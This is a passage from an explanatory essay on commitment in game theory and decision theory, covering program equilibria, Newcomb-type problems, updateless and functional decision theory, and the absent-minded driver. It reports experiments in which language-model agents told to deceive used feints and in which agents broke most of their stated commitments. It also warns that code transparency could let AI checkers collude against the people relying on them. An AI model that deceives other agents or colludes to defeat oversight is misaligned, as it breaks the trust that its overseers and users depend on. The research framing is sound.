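With more than two players, the advantage is no longer guaranteed. With several followers, a leader may also do strictly better by committing to a joint lottery over everyone's actions, which gives each follower a recommendation it is willing to follow. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* notes that this adds nothing with only one follower.

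Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that a computer can efficiently find the best mixed commitment in a two-player game. For each of the follower's actions, their method finds the most the leader can get from a commitment that makes that action a best reply. The leader then chooses the commitment with the highest payoff. In the game above, left is a best reply only if p is at least 2/3, and the row player can then get at most 2. Right is a best reply if p is at most 2/3, and the row player can then get at most 11/3, so it chooses the commitment that yields 11/3. By contrast, nobody knows an efficient method for finding a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game. An artificial agent may therefore find it easier to work out what to commit to than what will happen if it does not commit.

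### The follower must see the commitment, believe it, and still be free to respond

If the row player binds itself to bottom in secret, the column player still picks left, and the row player gets 1, less than its baseline. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but bottom against left yields 1 in their game.) A commitment made after the column player has picked left has the same result.

Announcing a choice is not enough either. As Conitzer explains, a row player that only says it will play bottom would always gain by playing top instead. The column player anticipates this and picks left.

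The column player responds to what it believes, so a row player that only appeared to be bound to bottom would get 4. This gives the column player a reason to demand proof. Proof is harder to give for a mixture, because a single play of top does not reveal whether its probability was 0.66 or 1. The column player would have to inspect the device that draws the lot. (A predictor, which responds to a forecast of the agent's choice, is a special kind of follower.)

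Kyle Bagwell argued in 1995 that committing first can lose its advantage if the other player sees the commitment even slightly imperfectly. Suppose the row player commits to top or bottom, and the column player sees the wrong row 1 per cent of the time. There is no equilibrium in which the row player commits to bottom for certain, because the column player would then treat any sighting of top as an error and pick right regardless, and the row player could switch to top and get 4. The only equilibrium without randomisation is top and left, the outcome of the game without commitment. The argument works however small the chance of error, as long as it is not zero.

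Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that a mixed equilibrium restores most of the advantage. In this game the row player commits to bottom about 98 per cent of the time and to top about 2 per cent. The column player always picks right when it sees bottom. When it sees top, it can no longer dismiss the sighting as an error, and it picks left about 51 per cent of the time. This makes the row player indifferent between its two commitments, since either gives it about 2.99. That payoff approaches 3 as the chance of error shrinks.

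The theory alone does not determine whether a nearly visible commitment is worth 0.99 or nothing, because that depends on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens gave reasons for expecting the one close to the leader's outcome. I find Bagwell's equilibrium less natural, since the column player ignores a signal that is right 99 times in 100, but its expectations are consistent.

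### When both agents try to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can commit and nothing distinguishes them, the natural baseline is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each goes straight with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 8/3. If one driver alone can visibly throw away the steering wheel, the other swerves and the committed driver gets 4, a gain of 4/3 over the baseline.

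Now suppose both drivers decide at the same moment whether to throw away the wheel. If only one does, the other sees it and swerves, but if both do, they crash. A driver gains by throwing away the wheel as long as the other is less than 40 per cent likely to do the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, each does it with probability 0.4, so both commit and crash 16 per cent of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is only 2.4. Each driver's commitment is reasonable given what the other may do, yet both would be better off if neither could commit.

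Daniel Kokotajlo described a wider version of this in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*. If the first to commit wins, each agent has a reason to commit earlier than the other. The earlier it commits, the less it knows about the other agents and what they want, so it is more likely to bind itself to something disastrous. It may even have a reason to avoid learning what others have committed to. A driver can be made to swerve if he is known to be watching, but not if he is known to have his eyes shut. Good's theorem does not apply to the driver who watches, because the other driver responds to the fact that he is watching.

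A commitment that depends on what the other agent has committed to can remove some of this pressure. Suppose a driver commits to swerve if the other driver has made the same conditional commitment, and to go straight with probability one quarter if the other driver is bound to go straight. Two such drivers get 3 each. A driver who binds himself to go straight against one of them expects three quarters of 4, which is also 3, so he gains nothing. If the probability were slightly higher than one quarter, binding himself would leave him worse off.

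If this deterrent fails and the other driver has already thrown away the wheel, the conditional driver expects 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by swerving. The deterrent also has no effect on an agent that committed before considering that others might respond this way. And two agents with different ideas of a fair outcome may each treat the other as the aggressor.

### Programs that read each other's code

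For conditional commitments to work, each agent must be able to check the other's. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, trace the idea to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz.

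The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so without commitments both defect and get 1. An unconditional commitment does not help the player who makes it. A player bound to cooperate gets 0, because the other defects, and a player bound to defect still gets 1.

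Tennenholtz's program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player that submits a different program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. Compared with the baseline, each player gains 2 from the conditional commitment.

CliqueBot is brittle because it defects against a program that differs from it by even a single space. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

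DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the length limit is large enough, as Critch and colleagues showed in 2022. This result is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove that both cooperate, and the search finds that proof.

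Programs could also simulate each other instead of looking for proofs, but if both simply do this, they never finish. To avoid this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program in 2019 that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The nested simulations eventually end because one of the simulated programs cooperates without starting another simulation.

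Readable code does not guarantee a good outcome. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if nobody randomises in an equilibrium of the original game, it is still an equilibrium when players submit programs. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium. In Chicken, a program that always goes straight and one that always swerves are also in equilibrium.

Real agents rarely see all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The model reduces to the full program game when the distribution always identifies the true opponent, and to the original game when the distribution never changes with the opponent. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as more successful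 programs spread through a population. They regard this as a danger in some settings. Cooperation between two AI systems that are supposed to check each other may be collusion against the people who rely on the check.

### A robot that commits so that a human can plan

A leader may also commit to help the follower. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for a robot that does not know what a human wants and tries to keep many possible goals within the human's reach. Leaving aside discounting, they measure a human's power by squaring the probability of attaining each possible goal, adding up the squares and taking the base-2 logarithm.

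Suppose a robot opens the garden gate when a human presses one button and the street gate when she presses another. If the buttons are unlabeled and she presses one at random, she reaches the place she wants with probability 1/2. Her power is the logarithm of 1/4 + 1/4, which is −1 bit. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, she can reach either place with certainty, and her power is 1 bit. The robot gains 2 bits by its own measure, although it still opens the same gates in response to the same buttons.

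In the 2025 paper, the robot assumes a cautious human who plans as if the robot will take the worst action its commitments still allow. She therefore plans more boldly when the robot rules out actions. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to commit, not because it is realistic.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) states a formal result about a robot that fully maximises its objective and one perfectly rational human. The robot can bind itself at the start to any policy that does not randomise. The human gives some probability to every action the robot has not ruled out, and none of her possible goals concerns whether the robot commits. Under these assumptions, the robot does at least as well by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway as by doing anything else, and it generally does strictly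 better.

The robot behaves the same way whether or not it commits, so any given plan of the human's works equally well in both cases. After the commitment, she knows what the robot will do and can choose her best plan given that behavior. Her chance of attaining each goal therefore cannot fall, and neither can the robot's objective, which rises with each of those chances. The robot gains if her earlier beliefs would have led her to a worse plan, and gains nothing if she would have acted the same way anyway.

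The claim that no other commitment would be better looks too strong. Suppose a human may want a gate open or shut, and the robot secretly connects her two buttons to one of two mechanisms. The worn mechanism opens the gate 60 per cent of the time after the left button and 50 per cent after the right. The sound one always opens it after the right button and never after the left. She is 95 per cent sure that the robot will connect the worn one, so she presses left to open the gate and right to keep it shut. Those presses would always fail with the sound mechanism, so an uncommitted robot connects the worn one. Committing to the worn mechanism leaves her with a 60 per cent chance of opening the gate when she wants it open and a 50 per cent chance of keeping it shut when she wants it shut. Committing to the sound one would lead her to swap buttons and succeed every time. As in the leadership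 game, the best policy to commit to may differ from the one the leader would follow without commitment.

The 2026 paper also has an example of a conditional commitment. A human gives one of two orders and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. The robot commits to obeying only after she has confirmed the order a set number of times, and starts again if she fails to confirm. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation, and 0.958 if it asks for two, so the robot should ask for one.

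A full policy is usually too complicated to explain to a human. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot with a few buttons could label each with a different policy, choosing the set that best covers the human's possible goals. The human would then commit the robot to a policy by pressing the button for it.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test program games with them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand strategic code by giving them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and informative class names were removed, and 84 per cent of the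 time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Newer models may well do better, but a model that misjudges one program in eight has the kind of imperfect view of its opponent that Bagwell worried about.

Agents built on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each pairing had 10 independent runs of 10 stages. At each stage, the agents submitted programs that played 10 rounds, and each agent could then read its opponent's program before writing its next one. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

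Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents told to deceive tried most often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones whose code used feints, but they did not score substantially more than the agents they faced. The agents told not to deceive relied mostly on countermeasures and were the main ones to imitate their opponents directly. These results come from one model, and each program bound the agent that wrote it for only ten rounds.

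Other experiments let agents state a commitment without binding them to it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports the average percentage of commitments that agents broke over ten rounds, in groups where every agent ran on the same type of model.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (sharing a restaurant bill equally) | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol (going to a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded) | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
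| Tragedy of the commons (using a shared resource) | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (bearing a cost that benefits everyone) | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |

No type of model kept its commitments reliably in all four games. The Llama agents broke about 10 per cent of their commitments in the shared-resource game but nearly all of them in two other games, so a follower that knows which model an agent runs on still has little basis for deciding whether to believe it. This fits Conitzer's point that a statement alone gives the follower no reason to respond.

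The rates of broken commitments also changed over repeated rounds. In a public goods game, where each agent decides what to contribute to a common pot, the GPT agents broke 97 per cent of their commitments in the first round and 5 per cent in the last. The Claude agents' rate fell from 100 per cent to 8 per cent. The agents may have begun to keep cooperative promises, or they may have stopped making them and openly announced that they would contribute little. Only keeping cooperative promises would give another agent a reason to cooperate.

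## An agent whose choice is predicted

A predictor forecasts what an agent will do and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. She does not have to see a commitment, whereas a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel gains only if the other driver sees it happen. The standard example of such a prediction is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

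An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Assume that the agent cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

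| What the agent does | Payoff if the predictor is right (99%) | Payoff if she is wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |

Evidential decision theory values an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it had done it. The last column gives those values, so an evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent counts only what its act brings about, and it reasons differently:

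1. The predictor has made her forecast and left. The opaque box is full with some probability p, which the choice cannot affect.
2. Taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000 × p.
3. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.
4. Taking both is better by 1,000, whatever p is.

The causal agent knows that it will take both boxes and that the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, so it expects the opaque box to be empty. It still has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind, because changing its mind now would not put money in the opaque box.

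### Binding before the prediction and after it

Suppose that, before the predictor examines the causal agent, someone offers the agent a device that will make it take one box. The predictor will base her forecast partly on the device, so using it raises the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99 and the agent's expected payoff from 11,000 to 990,000. By the agent's own causal reasoning, the commitment is worth 979,000 before its cost. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, treats it as uncontroversial that an agent should commit to one box if it can at this stage.

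The predictor only has to do slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability r, the commitment is worth 1,000,000 × (2r − 1) − 1,000, which is positive when r exceeds 50.05 per cent.

The baseline proof fails here because it requires the probabilities at a chance node to be the same for every plan. The probability of finding a full box depends on which plan the agent will follow.

Once the predictor has made her forecast, the same device is worth −1,000 to the causal agent, who would refuse it even if it were free. The probability of a full box is now fixed at p, so the device only ensures that the agent leaves $1,000 behind.

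Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this with a commitment that a causal agent would never want. In their example, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A causal agent that likes smoking would turn down a device that stopped it from smoking, however early the offer came. Unlike a predictor's prediction, the lesion doesn't depend on how the agent will choose, so the device would not remove it.

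A causal agent can sometimes gain from binding itself after a prediction, if its later choices would otherwise be unstable. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a story by Reed Richter in which Death has predicted whether a man will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. The man is an hour from either city, and jackals will eat him if he is still on the road when night falls in five hours. Each step towards Aleppo makes him more confident that Death is there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He walks back and forth for four hours before hurrying to the nearer city. Binding himself to one city at the start would not change where Death is waiting, but it would spare him those four hours of walking.

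### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic agent has nothing to gain by rewriting itself, assuming that the environment does not react to changes inside the agent. But an agent that a predictor is going to examine may benefit greatly from rewriting itself.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a causal agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without a precommitment, each copy will treat the other's move as fixed and defect, so each will get 1. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, it causes both copies to cooperate, and each gets 2. After the copying, a rewrite would change only one player and lower that player's payoff by 1, whatever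 the other did, so neither copy would make the change.

Soares and Fallenstein generalise from this. A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time t will install a successor that always does what would have been best by a causal calculation made at t. The successor takes one box if the predictor examines the agent after t, because the rewrite affects what she finds. It takes both boxes if she made her forecast before t. Its choice in otherwise identical problems therefore depends on when the predictor did her work, unlike the choice of an ordinary causal agent or of one that always takes one box.

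Suppose a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost her and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million to stop it. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent would pay, so an agent that would predictably pay could lose $100 million. If the agent binds itself to refuse before she obtains its source code, she will foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

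Suppose the researcher already has the original code, but the agent can still modify itself before she decides. She knows this and uses the code to predict whether it will. A causal agent treats her prediction as independent of anything it does now. If it expects her to release the virus, being bound to refuse would cost it at least $150 million, compared with $100 million if it remains free to pay. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the modification that would have protected it. The researcher can work out from the code that it will reason this way.

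Meacham considers the extreme case, in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent would then never want to bind itself to taking one box. For people this is only a thought experiment, but a program is in that position whenever somebody has read its code before it first runs.

### When the agent knows what the predictor did

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box when it sees the money there. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why she has to predict how the agent would respond to seeing the second box full. If she simply predicted how many boxes the agent would take, an agent that took both boxes when the second was full and one when it was empty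 would prove her wrong every time.

Evidential agents now have the same trouble as causal ones. An agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its own choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this, and the agent's expected payoff is again $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a commitment to take one box if the agent sees that it is full raises the payoff to $990,010, so the commitment is worth $979,010. Of the $990,010, $10 comes from the 1 per cent of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, since the agent can then still take the $1,000.

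A causal agent must bind itself before the prediction is made, but an evidential agent can wait until just before it looks in the box, because until then its commitment is still evidence that the money is there. The evidential agent would also pay up to 979,000 for a blindfold, because it would take one box if it couldn't see the money, and would expect 990,000. This is another exception to Good's theorem that free information never hurts.

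Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces nearly the same choice. He is dying in the desert when a driver offers him a lift, on condition that he pays her $1,000 once they reach the city. She cannot make him pay, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether he will. Rescue is worth $1,000,000 to him. Once he is in the city, causal and evidential reasoning both favour keeping the money. If he foresees that he will keep it, his expected value is $10,000, from a 1 per cent chance of a free rescue. If he can bind himself to pay, it is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. The gain is again $979,010, because every outcome is worth $1,000 less than the matching outcome with the transparent boxes.

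Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. They suggest that the moral overtones of cheating a rescuer may explain the difference.

In some cases, too, only the evidential agent needs a commitment. Meacham takes one from Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If it will win, the evidential agent would rather win $2 than $1, and if it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictions, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. Before the series starts, the evidential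 agent would pay up to $14 to be bound to bet on the Yankees.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* describes a harder case. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, an agent that will pay has an expected payoff of half of 10,000 minus half of 100, which is 4,950, while an agent that will refuse expects 0. A commitment to pay is therefore worth 4,950 to an agent that would otherwise refuse. The commitment raises the agent's expected payoff as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

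Suppose the agent learns that the coin has landed tails and updates by conditionalisation. Its probability for heads falls to zero. Paying would cost $100 and bring nothing, so the agent refuses, whether it reasons causally or evidentially. If someone now offered to bind it to pay, it would value being bound at −$100.

The hitchhiker who pays is alive because he was going to pay, but the agent that pays Omega when the coin lands tails would have been $100 richer if it had been the kind of agent that refuses. It is more like someone who buys insurance and never makes a claim: the policy was worth buying, even though the buyer lost money. However, an insurer can collect the premium in advance or enforce the contract, while Omega relies entirely on what the agent will choose to do.

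The agent has the same utilities and the same method of updating in both calculations. In the baseline proof, conditionalisation ensured that an option that is best later is also best in advance. It no longer ensures this when the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, because an agent that has seen tails gives no weight to heads.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

An updateless agent would pay Omega without any device. It picks a policy, a rule that assigns an act to everything it might observe, and judges policies by the probabilities it had before observing anything. It then does what the best policy prescribes for what it has observed. Paying on tails scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0, so it pays.

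Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, gives a different account of what depends on an agent's choice. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that other things may also compute. If two calculators are working out the same sum, it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving a different answer. Likewise, when an agent following this theory imagines taking both boxes, it also imagines that the predictor, who modelled the same function, foresaw that choice.

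MacDermott and colleagues set the theories side by side by writing down what each one maximises. Here do(…) means setting something from outside and following only what depends on it:

- Evidential: expected utility given the act and the observations.
- Causal: expected utility given do(act) and the observations.
- Functional: expected utility given do(policy), where other instances of the same decision function change along with it.

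The functional formula differs from the causal one in two ways. It evaluates a policy instead of an act, leaving out the observations, and it counts logical as well as physical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues consider each change separately. A causal agent that makes only the first change, becoming updateless, takes one box in both the opaque and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem but still defects against its copy. An agent that accepts logical dependence but updates on what it sees cooperates with its copy and takes one box in the opaque version, but takes both in the transparent version.

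The table gives the most that each agent would pay for a commitment, and the latest time at which it would do so.

| Case | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Functional agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 979,000, before the prediction | 0 | 0 |
| Transparent boxes | 979,010, before the prediction | 979,010, before it looks | 0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 979,010, before the driver judges him | 979,010, before he learns her verdict | 0 |
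| Counterfactual mugging | 4,950, before the toss and Omega's prediction | 4,950, before it learns how the coin landed | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | 1, before the copying | 0 | 0 |
| Ten bets on baseball | 0 | 14, before the first announcement | 0 |

The zeros in the last column illustrate Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that functional agents do not need binding precommitments. The claim depends on the predictor being able to forecast what the agent will do without one. If the driver in the desert could check a signed contract but could not tell from the hitchhiker's face whether he would pay, a functional hitchhiker would want the contract as much as anyone. He would also want one against an ordinary opponent who responds only to visible commitments.

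The theory's defenders also admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to work out what would be different if a mathematical function had a different output. Experiments can test causal dependence, at least in principle, but MacDermott and colleagues say a functional agent has no comparable way to learn what it needs to know. They think an updateless version of evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute, because it requires only observed correlations between policies and outcomes.

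Schwarz raises a different problem, about committing in advance to a general disposition. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box if she detects that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, but agents committed to taking one box in the original problem get only $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000. If the demon is also right 99 per cent of the time, the commitment costs $980,000 on average in the Revenge and gains $979,000 on average in the original problem. An agent should then make the commitment only if it thinks Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge.

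A reader of Schwarz's page replied that people constantly reward others for being predictably trustworthy and rarely punish them for it. That seems right about human life, but it supports the commitment only where predictors who reward trustworthiness are more common than those who punish it. An updateless agent would also have to estimate how common each kind is before settling on a policy.

### Can resolve replace the device?

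If an agent can decide in advance to leave the $1,000 and then do so, it has no reason to pay for a binding device. Edward McClennen defended this kind of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He thought that rational agents have this ability and that the standard theory is wrong to exclude it.

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if an agent that has it can expect to do at least as well as it would with any other, and that acts expressing a rational disposition are rational too. Parfit's story of the robber counts against the second claim. The man who takes the drug has good reason to make himself irrational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational.

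Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, tests an agent's resolve when no commitment device is available. A billionaire offers to pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get the money. The rules forbid side bets, hypnosis and similar tricks.

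At midnight you can foresee that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make you ill. If you are sure that you will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that we cannot form an intention just because having it would benefit us, since an intention to act needs a reason for the act itself. If he is right, an agent that would gladly pay for a device to bind its future choice may be unable to get the same result by resolving to act.

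Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects that past plans should not change present preferences. The toxin is just as unpleasant for someone who planned to drink it as for someone who did not. If adopting the plan did change what the agent prefers, the agent is following its preferences in the ordinary way, and the plan worked by altering the agent, much as a drug would. If the plan did not change what the agent prefers, the agent is choosing something it likes less, and a defender of resolve has to explain why that is rational.

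Andreou defends the second option. She treats preferences as comparative evaluations, which not every choice has to reflect. A person may act from habit, or carry out an earlier plan without deliberating again. So resolve requires only that a rational agent may sometimes decline to reconsider a decision, even if the plan has not made the toxin any more attractive. She surveys arguments that this can be rational, including one that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads the agent to choose an option it likes less than another.

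Andreou also questions how the conflict arises. Actions and ways of deliberating can each be evaluated as a whole or moment by moment. She suggests that the verdicts on them conflict only if one is judged as a whole and the other moment by moment. In the toxin puzzle, intending to drink and then drinking is better, taken as a whole, than doing neither. Judged moment by moment, neither drinking nor deliberating in a way that leads to drinking has any benefit when the time to drink comes. Judging both the same way removes the inconsistency, but a critic like Gustafsson can still ask why an agent holding the glass should judge the whole when it has already formed the intention.

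Gauthier's later paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994) adopts a narrower test. An agent should continue with a plan if it can expect to do better by continuing than it would have done had it never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being left in the desert. The toxin drinker also passes. But an agent that has seen tails in counterfactual mugging fails, because it would have kept its $100 if it had never planned to pay. So one can accept resolve in Parfit's case and reject it in Omega's, whereas an updateless agent pays in both.

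Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Their main reason is that agents that do so end up richer. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, this argument assumes that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table but reject that assumption, and say that a predictor who rewards people for leaving money behind has made it profitable to be irrational. Schwarz holds a similar view. He thinks an agent that bound itself in time will take one box, but will not be *deciding* to, because by then it is only executing a plan.

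Meacham points out that willpower is no use to an agent that always follows standard decision theory. The agent would act on a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and it will not carry out a plan that conflicts with the theory.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that when a rational agent does badly only because it cannot bind itself, that inability is to blame, not the theory it follows. Meacham rejects this defence because an agent that has a device for binding itself faces a different decision problem, and its success there does not excuse the theory's advice in the original one. The defence would work if every possible theory failed without binding, but he shows that some do not.

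Meacham's own example is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and utilities. The agent need not have made a resolution or a plan beforehand. A critic may ask why an agent should defer to beliefs it has since improved on. Meacham replies that the critic is assuming the point in dispute, that the best act is the one with the highest expected utility by current beliefs. He adds that the agent does use new information, because what it should do depends on what it has learned. But he concedes that it is unclear which beliefs should count as initial. They might be the first ones the agent had, or the ones it ought to have had before seeing any evidence.

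He also admits that some of the theory's recommendations are strange. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 7, and an evening of drinking 0. By her own lights, going is better only if she is more than 70 per cent sure that she will stay sober. If she is less sure, her uncommitted baseline is the 7 from staying at home, and a device that reliably kept her sober at the bar would be worth 3, even if it would be rational for her to stay sober without it.

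## An agent that forgets, and an agent with endless choices

The proof that an ideal agent gains nothing from commitment assumed that the agent remembers everything and has a last choice to reason back from. If either assumption fails, the agent can gain by binding itself, even though its utilities are fixed and nobody is responding to it or predicting it.

Ordinary forgetting is the easy case. Meacham mentions an agent who knows that a coin landed heads but will forget before she can bet on it. Suppose a correct call pays $10. Without a commitment she will have to guess, which has an expected value of $5, so committing now to call heads gains her another $5. A note recording the result would work just as well. The harder case is an agent that forgets whether it has already made the choice it faces.

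### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second takes him home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

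He cannot plan to take the second exit, because any instruction he gives himself applies at both. Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. He does better by randomising afresh at each exit. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p²:

expected payoff = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the payoff is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The two draws must be separate, because a single lottery in the bar between "always exit" and "always continue" is worth at most 1.

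Now suppose he adopts the 2/3 plan and reaches an exit. He knew he would, so he has learned nothing. If he made this trip many times, he would arrive at the second exit twice for every three arrivals at the first, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Whether he still prefers his plan depends on whether he thinks changing his mind would affect his choice only at this exit or at both.

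### If a new choice applies at both exits

Suppose the driver assumes that whatever probability r of continuing he picks now also applies at the other exit. The new plan is then worth 4r − 3r² if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3r if he is at the second. Weighting these values by his probabilities of being at each exit, 3/5 and 2/5, gives 8/5 for his original plan and a maximum of 9/5 at r = 1/3. So he now wants to continue with probability 1/3, even though that plan was worth only 1 when he was in the bar.

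The same question then arises about the new plan. If p is the plan he has been following, he gives probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit, and a new choice of r scores

[4r − 3r² + p(4 − 3r)] / (1 + p)

This is highest when 4 − 6r − 3p = 0. A plan survives reconsideration only if the best r equals p, which gives 9p = 4, or p = 4/9. Judged from the bar, that plan is worth 16/9 − 16/27 = 32/27. A driver who foresees that he will reason like this therefore expects 32/27 if he doesn't commit, and binding himself to the 2/3 plan gains him 36/27 − 32/27 = 4/27, or about 0.15.

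The driver's reasoning on the road is odd because he uses his old plan to work out how likely he is to be at the second exit, while supposing that he was already following the new plan at the first. If he had been exiting more often, he would have been less likely to reach the second exit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the state of the world must not depend on the act, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first.

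### If only the present choice changes

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. In their analysis, the driver controls only the choice at the exit where he is, and takes his conduct at the other exit as given. With the 2/3 plan in force there, his options are:

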